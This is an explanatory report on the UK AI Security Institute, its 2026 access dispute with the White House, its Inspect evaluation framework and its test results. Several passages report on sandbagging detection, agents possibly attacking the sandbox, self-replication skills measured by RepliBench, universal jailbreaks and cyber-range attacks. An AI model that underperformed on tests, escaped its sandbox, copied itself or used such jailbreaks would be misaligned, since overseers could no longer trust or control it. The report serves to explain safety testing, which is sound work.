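# How the UK AI Security Institute Tests Frontier AI Models, and Its Inspect Framework

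## What the institute is and how it gets access to models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. AISI also conducts and funds research into making AI systems safer, and it publishes Inspect, the open-source software it uses to write and run evaluations.

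AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer consents. In autumn 2026, the White House asked two of the most important developers not to give AISI this access.

### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The bar rises as models improve, so a model that counted in 2024 would not count now. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to meet this definition, because it expected to learn the most from them about where the technology was heading.

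An evaluation is a planned test of a model. A capability test measures what the model can do when testers push it to do its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do of its own accord, such as whether it deceives its operator when lying would help it finish a task. A model may be able to do something it has no tendency to do, so capability and propensity need separate evidence. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers attack these safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get past them.

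To interpret a result, you need to know which of these it measures. A model that knows a lot of dangerous biology may still do little harm if its safeguards hold, and weak safeguards may matter little if the model knows too little to help anyone. A model's propensities can also distort its capability score. If it plays down its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the score comes out too low. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, listed experiments in detecting sandbagging among the year's new work.

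An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps by itself. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), written by its chair Ian Hogarth, explained why agents would change the institute's job. Until then, much of the worry was that models would give sensitive knowledge to a bad actor, like a better and less censored search engine. An agent might also carry out the actions itself.

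### From taskforce to institute

Hogarth, a technology investor, had joined the government in June 2023 to lead what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the time, DSIT employed one AI researcher, the Secretary of State's adviser on AI policy. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

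DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its three functions were to develop and run evaluations, drive basic research on AI safety, and help information pass between governments, companies, academics and the public.

DSIT argued that the state should test models because most evaluations of the leading ones took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. For example, to judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, a tester has to know what real help would look like.

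In the same paper, DSIT set limits on the institute's role that still apply. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any model safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. DSIT also admitted that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work.

The institute's first list of things to test covered cyber-crime, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, the risk of losing control of AI systems, and "societal impacts", which included biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont called this a "more focused remit". Some of the social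 research continued, and later in 2025 the institute published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people.

### Staff, money and leadership

The institute grew from that single researcher in June 2023 to about two dozen by February 2024 and over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. DSIT (2026) put the technical staff at over 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The department has set aside £240 million of its research budget for AISI over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

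Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. DSIT reports median pay of £61,431 for the department and its agencies together. Thirteen employees were paid more than the best-paid director, who earned between £205,000 and £210,000, and the highest-paid of them received £312,000. These figures show that the department can pay specialists well above the usual scale, but they do not separate out AISI, so it is unclear how often the department does this for people who test models.

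The institute has had at least three directors since November 2024. Oliver Ilott was director then, with Jade Leung as chief technology officer, and became an interim director general at DSIT in August 2025. Adam Beaumont was director by December 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, one of the first research directors and later chief scientist, had left that post by October 2026. The institute had links to the security services before it changed its name. By May 2024, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

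### How the work spread beyond testing

Testing a model can measure how dangerous it is but does not by itself make it safer. The founding paper had also allowed for research on safer systems, and the institute gradually took up that work. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* described a call for outside collaborators on safeguards and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The institute had also launched a bounty for new evaluations and begun funding research into risks to society as a whole.

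The institute published a formal research agenda in May 2025. techUK (2025), the trade body for British technology firms, highlighted the institute's work on keeping AI systems under meaningful human control, the chance that AI could disrupt society widely, and AI's power to influence or manipulate opinion. The agenda covered remedies as well as risks, including stronger safeguards, ways to contain models that might misbehave, and alignment, the attempt to make models pursue the goals their makers intend.

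By the end of that year, remedies were a large part of the work. The institute had found dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards through red-teaming (testing by playing the attacker) with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it worked with developers on fixes. According to Beaumont, its grant programmes drew thousands of proposals. In October 2026 AISI published research on whether filtering the training data of open-weight protein models (models whose files anyone can download) works as a safeguard. The same day it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting downloads of such a tool gives less protection than it seems to.

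AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement of 12 October, turned to how developers work. The institute argued that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during development. AISI has mainly tested models shortly before release, which is too late if a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. The institute's answer was to help the industry agree on technical practices and controls that might later feed into formal standards.

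### What developers promised and what they kept

The institute's access to models began with a series of government requests. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that, before the Bletchley summit, ministers encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. At the summit, 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, though no law required them to. techUK (2024) described the agreement as a commitment by several companies to let governments evaluate their models.

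Individual agreements then made the promise more concrete. DSIT reported in 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The published descriptions give little detail on testing terms and more on research. In late 2025 the institute signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared access to data, joint publications and work on several alignment questions, including how to monitor a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). The UK government also has broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with AISI.

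The developer decides whether to share a given model, how early, and on what conditions, and it alone decides whether to release the model afterwards. AISI withholds much of what it finds. Ilott and Leung said this was because the material is sensitive, and techUK added that publishing the detailed results and methods could let someone manipulate the tests. The public therefore has to take some of the value of these agreements on trust.

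None of this applies to models that have already been released. The institute regularly tests those too, and it needs no one's permission to test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers' cooperation gives the institute a chance to find a dangerous ability or a weakness in the safeguards before a model's public release.

Developers were slow to show that goodwill. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to let the institute test their models before release. A month later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to access some models, and it wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Hogarth was more positive in his progress report that month. He reported that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, which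 he did not name, and that he saw "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since one early test and some willing conversations were still much less than the summit had seemed to promise.

Access improved over the following months. By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, and Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced ones. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30. The institute also tests released models, and neither total shows how many models it had early access to or for how long.

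### The American partner

Most of the important developers are American, so AISI needed a working relationship with Washington from the start. In April 2024 the British and American ministers responsible, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, signed an agreement between AISI and its new counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. They committed the two bodies to work "interoperably" on testing, standards and research, meaning that each should be able to understand and use the other's tests. The next month AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to stay close to the Americans.

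The institutes published results from joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The US body has since changed its name, and by October 2026 AISI was referring to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a fellow technical authority. The partnership assumed that each government wanted the other to see new models early, but in 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

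### The dispute of autumn 2026

The US government had tightened its control over new models during the summer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the government had temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

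This affected AISI in September, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, a model "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not had access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House left both outlets' questions unanswered.

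Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed, but the total is uncertain. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the three models of 22 September and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation, but neither had replied when the article appeared.

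A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that the United States wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first. The second was that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is plausible for the summer of 2026 but fits badly with the previous two years, when the American and British institutes had tested new models together.

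On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its objection. Butcher (2026), citing the newspaper, wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. This figure excludes the earlier case of Mythos 5.1, for which the wait must have been longer.

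Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their models, while Politico had called it a request. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the outcome as permission for American developers to give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On that reading, companies may share their models, as they could before September, but Washington doesn't require them to, and a second request could stop them just as quickly.

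### What the law allows

British law gives AISI no power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take new legislation. AISI therefore cannot require early access, set a minimum time for testing or delay a release. If a developer refuses access, the institute can test the public version after launch.

The government once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which means establishing it by an act of Parliament. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung called this "a critical step" towards the power and independence the institute needed. Two years later, it still had no power to demand access to a model.

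In October 2026, Narayan was preparing to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to warn in a speech on 12 October that the AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The amendments, as Butcher described them, would tighten the rules under which operators of critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. They would not oblige developers to show AISI anything. In its statement on best practice, published on the day set for the speech, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

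## Choosing, building and running a test with Inspect

AISI cannot test every new model, so it starts with the ones it thinks are most likely to be dangerous. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists two factors in that judgement: how much computing power the developer used for training, and how easily people will be able to access the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) acknowledges that relying on computing power could miss other risky systems.

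A released model can also be worth retesting if its developer connects it to web search or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), or if outsiders publish better software for turning it into an agent.

### From a possible harm to a test

AISI favours risk areas where the harm could be very large and where the government's expertise helps. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from something an AI model can do to someone getting hurt.

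To attack a power company with a chatbot's help, an inexperienced criminal would have to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, get into the network and move through it to the machines that matter. A test of code-writing covers only one of those steps, and a low score would not be very reassuring, because AISI has found that results can vary greatly between areas of cyber security. The prompts in a test for this risk should also sound like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

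Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a safer stand-in task. They need experts to check that success at this task is evidence about whether a model could cause the real harm.

In October 2024, AISI was still working towards its long-term aim of deciding in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Without a threshold, someone has to judge after the test how worrying a score is.

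### Four types of test

A question set takes the fewest resources to run of any test. One early AISI set had 101 questions on microbiology. For open-ended questions, a second model grades the answers using marking instructions written by experts, and AISI compares its grades with those of human experts. A question set covers many topics quickly, but it does not resemble the way people use a model. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

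Agent tasks are also automated, but the model has to take actions. Testers put it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, prompts and help with errors. AISI often uses capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the agent must find a hidden string of text, the "flag", on a target computer. Marking these takes no judgement because a program can check whether the agent submitted the right string.

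A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. It tests whether the agent can combine skills that CTFs test individually. Ranges are more realistic, but one range gives testers far fewer separate results than a collection of CTFs. In 2024 AISI had not decided whether to focus on narrow tasks or larger, more realistic ones.

In expert red teaming, specialists interact with the model and follow up whatever looks interesting. They may work through a planned scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This reveals much more than an automated score. But it takes a lot of expert time, and the experts usually try each scenario only once, so luck can affect the result.

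A human uplift study compares people who have the AI model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. This is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps. In AISI's early work with the security company Trail of Bits, experts judged that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks in a cyber-attack. But the study did not measure how people did without a model, so it could not show how much the model helped.

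Uplift studies take too long to run for every model and every risk. AISI can use an occasional study to learn what level of ability starts to matter, then use automated tests to check whether models reach it.

### Three tiers of testing

Testers may have little time before a release, so the pilot scheme AISI described in October 2024 starts with quick tests and adds slower ones only if the results justify them.

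| Tier | Main work | Time | When AISI uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days of testing; one to two weeks including checks and reporting | First, to spot possible concerns |
| 2, standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier models in an area of concern |
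| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying findings in tier 2 |

The scheme has an obvious weakness, because if the automated tests in the first tier miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the slower tests that might have found it. AISI listed this as an open question and called the scheme a work in progress. No title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions the tiers, so it is unclear whether the institute still uses them.

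AISI also saves time by preparing before the model arrives. It designs and reviews the experiments and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Testers can't finalise the prompts and settings until they have the model, because they need to adjust them to it.

### Making the score mean something

A score needs a baseline, which is a result to compare it with. AISI compares models with earlier models and with people. A human baseline depends on who takes part, how long they get, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. "Better than a human" could therefore mean better than an unmotivated volunteer or better than a professional who had a full day.

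Testers also have to draw out what the model can do, which they call elicitation. They try different prompts, tools and settings, and may fine-tune the model or break its safeguards. AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version alongside the one the public will get, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. Even so, it said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model.

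Elicitation can also push a score too high. If testers adjust a prompt until the model solves twenty particular tasks, the prompt may work well only on those twenty. AISI therefore tunes its methods on development tasks and measures the result on separate test tasks.

It is hard to guess which adjustments will help. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI-led experiment in which two unnamed models tried two collections of CTFs, InterCode and Cybench. One model solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks with the ordinary prompt, but only about 62% or 63% with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or included a worked example.

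When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents often found a simple workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. On InterCode, however, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. In a statistical analysis of the exercise, the only significant effect of any setting was that a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score. The choice of task collection mattered more than any setting. The exercise covered only two models, and AISI has since found that limiting an agent's computing budget can make it appear much less capable than it is.

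### What Inspect does

Inspect is a framework for the programming language Python. UK AISI's guide, *Inspect*, describes a test, or "task", as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input, such as a question, and a target, such as the right answer. The solver produces an answer to each sample, either by sending the question to the model once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Because these parts are separate, a tester can give the same task to another model, or try a better agent, without rewriting the rest.

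Scorers range from a simple text match to a program the tester writes. A text match would wrongly treat "2x+3" and "3+2x" as different answers, so the guide's example for mathematics uses a model to judge whether the two expressions are equivalent. For a coding task, a program could run the model's code and check what it does. Model graders need some care because, in the guide's example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another.

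Here is a complete task that asks about capital cities:

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import generate
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def capitals():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(input="What is the capital of Australia?", target="Canberra"),
            Sample(input="What is the capital of Turkey?", target="Ankara"),
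        ],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The first four lines load the parts of Inspect that the test needs. `@task` marks the function below it as a test that Inspect can find by name, and `def capitals():` names it `capitals`. `return Task(` begins the definition of the test. The `dataset` line opens a list, and each `Sample` line adds a question and its right answer. `solver=generate()` sends each question to the model and collects the reply. `scorer=includes()` marks the reply correct if it contains that answer.

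If you save this as `capitals.py`, the command `inspect eval capitals.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna` runs it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and `inspect view` opens the results. The scorer is easy to fool and would mark the reply "Sydney, not Canberra" as correct.

### One agent sample, from prompt to log

A CTF uses the same three parts, with an agent as the solver and the flag as the target. Inspect starts a sandbox, in this case a Docker container (an isolated environment that shares a host computer), and copies the sample's files into it. It then sends the model the instructions and a description of the tools it can use, such as a command line.

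The model cannot run commands itself, so it replies with a request, for example to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and makes its next request, and this repeats until the agent submits the right flag, runs out of submissions or reaches a limit. The guide's example allows three submissions and 30 messages, and a tester can also limit time, tokens or cost. An agent has a better chance with three submissions than with one, so testers need to check this setting before they compare scores.

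The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag, and Inspect saves the result and the transcript in a log. According to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically includes the instructions, the agent's comments and its tool calls, and can be dozens of pages long.

Inspect stays outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that nothing therefore happens inside unless Inspect starts it. This arrangement isn't completely safe, and in 2025 AISI was already considering that an agent might try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

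### How certain is a score?

Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks. Its score is 50%, but it might have done better or worse on 40 other tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 34% to 66%. A second model that scored 60% on a similar set might not be any better.

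Inspect can calculate all this. For pass-or-fail results, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* instead recommends the Wilson interval, which gives about 35% to 65% here. The choice of formula matters more when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If the model solved all 40 tasks, the ordinary formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from about 91% to 100%.

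Now suppose the model tries each task five times and succeeds in 100 of the 200 attempts. If it solved the same 20 tasks every time and failed the other 20 every time, the 160 extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the standard error should still be about 8 points. Replacing 40 with 200 in the formula would wrongly cut it to about 3.5 points.

In general, with *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error is

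√((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

where *B* is how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same task (both measured as variances). Repeating the tasks shrinks only *W*. Say the model has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, so that *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. Five attempts reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 6.7, and no number of repeats can get it below 6.3. To do better, you need more tasks.

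By default, Inspect averages the repeated attempts into one score for each task, which avoids treating them as 200 independent results. Anthropic recommends this method too. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Tasks may also be related, for example if ten of them involve the same piece of software. Testers can group these in Inspect so that the standard error accounts for the connection.

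Inspect can report the chance that a model succeeds at least once in several attempts, or the chance that it succeeds every time. Either can be more useful than the average success rate. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure matters when an attacker can keep trying, and the second matters to someone who needs a reliable assistant.

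### The tools around Inspect

Inspect Evals saves testers from writing well-known tests again. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced it in November 2024 as a collection of dozens of tests, built with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. It now has more than 200. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

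The sandboxing toolkit gives testers three options. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes can handle larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox runs separate virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI's guidance tells testers to consider what tools the model may use, how to stop it from breaking out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. Agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests have already acted against real people and organisations, as the institute disclosed in 2026.

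After a test, Inspect Scout helps testers work out why the model succeeded or failed by searching thousands of transcripts for problems. AISI built it with the software group Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can detect, among other things, refusals, faulty test environments and signs that the model knows it is being tested. Testers can check its findings against human-labelled examples.

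In the joint exercise, an automated scan found internet-access failures in almost all of the 40 or so hard tasks but in very few easy ones, so some of the hard tasks may have been hard because the agent could not download what it needed. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, helps a person follow an agent's work more closely and check an interpretation against the transcript.

Another tool, optstop, saves computing power. Testers often run every task the same number of times, even when the answer is already clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that keeps running tasks where uncertainty is high and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough.

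The Engineering Playbook covers what else an organisation needs to use these tools. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, divides the work into five layers: writing evaluations, isolating them, connecting to model providers, giving researchers a platform, and running very large models. The connection layer, for example, lets an organisation track what its researchers send to the providers and how much it costs.

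### Who uses Inspect, and its drawbacks

AISI uploaded the first versions of Inspect in April 2024 and dates its public release to May. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists the framework under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Inspect had reached version 0.3.287 by 31 October 2026.

Several outside testers rely on Inspect. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, an American evaluator, has built its platform on top of Inspect. AISI also helped its American partner, which was called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, to adopt the sandboxing tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Inspect tasks it used for several of its benchmark results.

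One alternative to Inspect is Vivaria, METR's earlier platform. It has a narrower purpose, which the website Brain Drip describes as studying how capable an agent can become with the best prompts and scaffold. Inspect handles both this kind of work and simple question sets, and METR now calls it "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Singapore's government testers ran their part of the joint exercise on another tool, Moonshot. Harbor, a framework for agent tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, is less of an alternative because an add-on lets Inspect run Harbor's tasks.

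Inspect requires more skill and computing resources from its users than a ready-made testing service would. They need to know some Python, and some tests in Inspect Evals need up to 32 GB of memory. Generality Labs suggests having 100 GB of free disk space for the whole collection.

The software also changes quickly. UK AISI's *Changelog* records at least eleven versions in October 2026, several of which could break existing code. Some changes can alter scores. One October version fixed two scorers that could give full marks when the target answer ended up empty, and another changed the order in which some tests present text and images. To compare a new result with an old one, you need to know which version of Inspect produced each.

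## What the tests have found and how to read the scores

In spring 2024, the best models AISI tested could answer science questions about as well as people with PhDs, but they failed every programming task that would take a person more than four hours. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. The tests changed along with the models, so comparing the scores takes care.

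### The first results

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it ran in April. It tested five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

All five models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of lab work. They had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. For comparison, AISI gave questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often.

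The human baseline came from few people. Two experts answered the basic biology questions, three answered those on chemistry and on lab automation, and eleven people divided up the advanced biology questions. The model that graded the answers rarely marked a wrong one as right, but it often differed from human graders on which were partly right. Yellow's poor result depended on how partly right answers were judged, so it is less certain than the others.

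The five models also tried 83 CTFs meant for high-school students and 12 meant for university students, with three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Solutions to public CTFs may appear in a model's training data, so AISI wrote ten new CTFs. The models did about as well on these, which suggests they had not simply memorised the answers.

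Only Purple, Green and Blue took the agent tests. The short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer, would take a professional less than an hour, and the long ones between four and 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. AISI contradicted itself about whether Green tried the long tasks, so Green's result on them is uncertain. The models tended to start with a good plan but did not test their work properly or correct their early mistakes.

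The published safeguard results leave out Yellow, so AISI's headline that "all tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable" applies to only four of the five models. When AISI asked harmful questions without using an attack, most models usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of one private set. When AISI used fairly basic attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not make the models much less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too.

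Because AISI referred to the models by colour names, a business choosing a chatbot could not tell which one was Green and avoid it, and other testers could not repeat the work on the same model or check whether its developer had since fixed it. AISI did send each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

### Two reports that named the models

AISI and the US AI Safety Institute named both the models they jointly tested in late 2024 and the models they compared them with. The table draws on their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December).

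| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

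Neither model was far ahead overall. The clearest advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. The table has two figures for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks because the institutes gave 36% in their summary and 46% in the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The best comparison model scored 46%, so o1 was ten points behind it by the first figure and level with it by the second.

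Both reports name the models, so a reader can also compare their results. In November, the upgraded Sonnet had the highest score on the British apprentice-level test, at 36%. In December, the best comparison model scored 46%, although the comparison models were the same Sonnet and the three earlier models from November. AISI may have changed the agent software or how it counted repeated attempts, or it may not have run every comparison model in November. The ten-point difference is larger than the gap between Sonnet and its closest rival in November, so it would be unwise to rank models using scores from different reports.

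UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for Sonnet or o1; only US AISI published its own. UK AISI did report that it could routinely get round Sonnet's safeguards. The o1 report has no safeguard results, and the version of o1 that the institutes tested did not yet have all the protections planned for the public release. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or ready for release.

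### Two years of results together

By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models and could look for trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* again omits the models' names, but it covers much more than the earlier publications.

The best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone at the start of a security career, in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which usually call for more than ten years' experience. Models' success rate on ordinary programming tasks that take a person at least an hour also rose, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

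In chemistry and biology, AISI reported that models beat its expert baseline by up to 60%. The questions were hard, so experts scored only 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. A score 60% higher than 38% is about 61%, so even the best model got many of the biology questions wrong.

A separate study gives better evidence of practical help. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the lab. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out, though AISI found in other studies that novices can succeed at hard lab tasks with a model's help.

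AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. The tests are simplified. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. A model would have to complete all these steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

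Some safeguards had improved since 2024, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. AISI also compared two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Harmful answers on other subjects were often much easier to get. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and AISI attributed most of the difference between models to how much effort developers had put into safeguards.

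### The jump in cyber ability in 2026

At the end of 2025, models were still poor at long attacks. On one cyber range with nine flags, they increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the other two. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

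OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. According to Digital Today, it succeeded in two of ten attempts at a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It also averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest CTFs, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but that gap is too small to show much about which model was better. It matters more that the two models came from different companies. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

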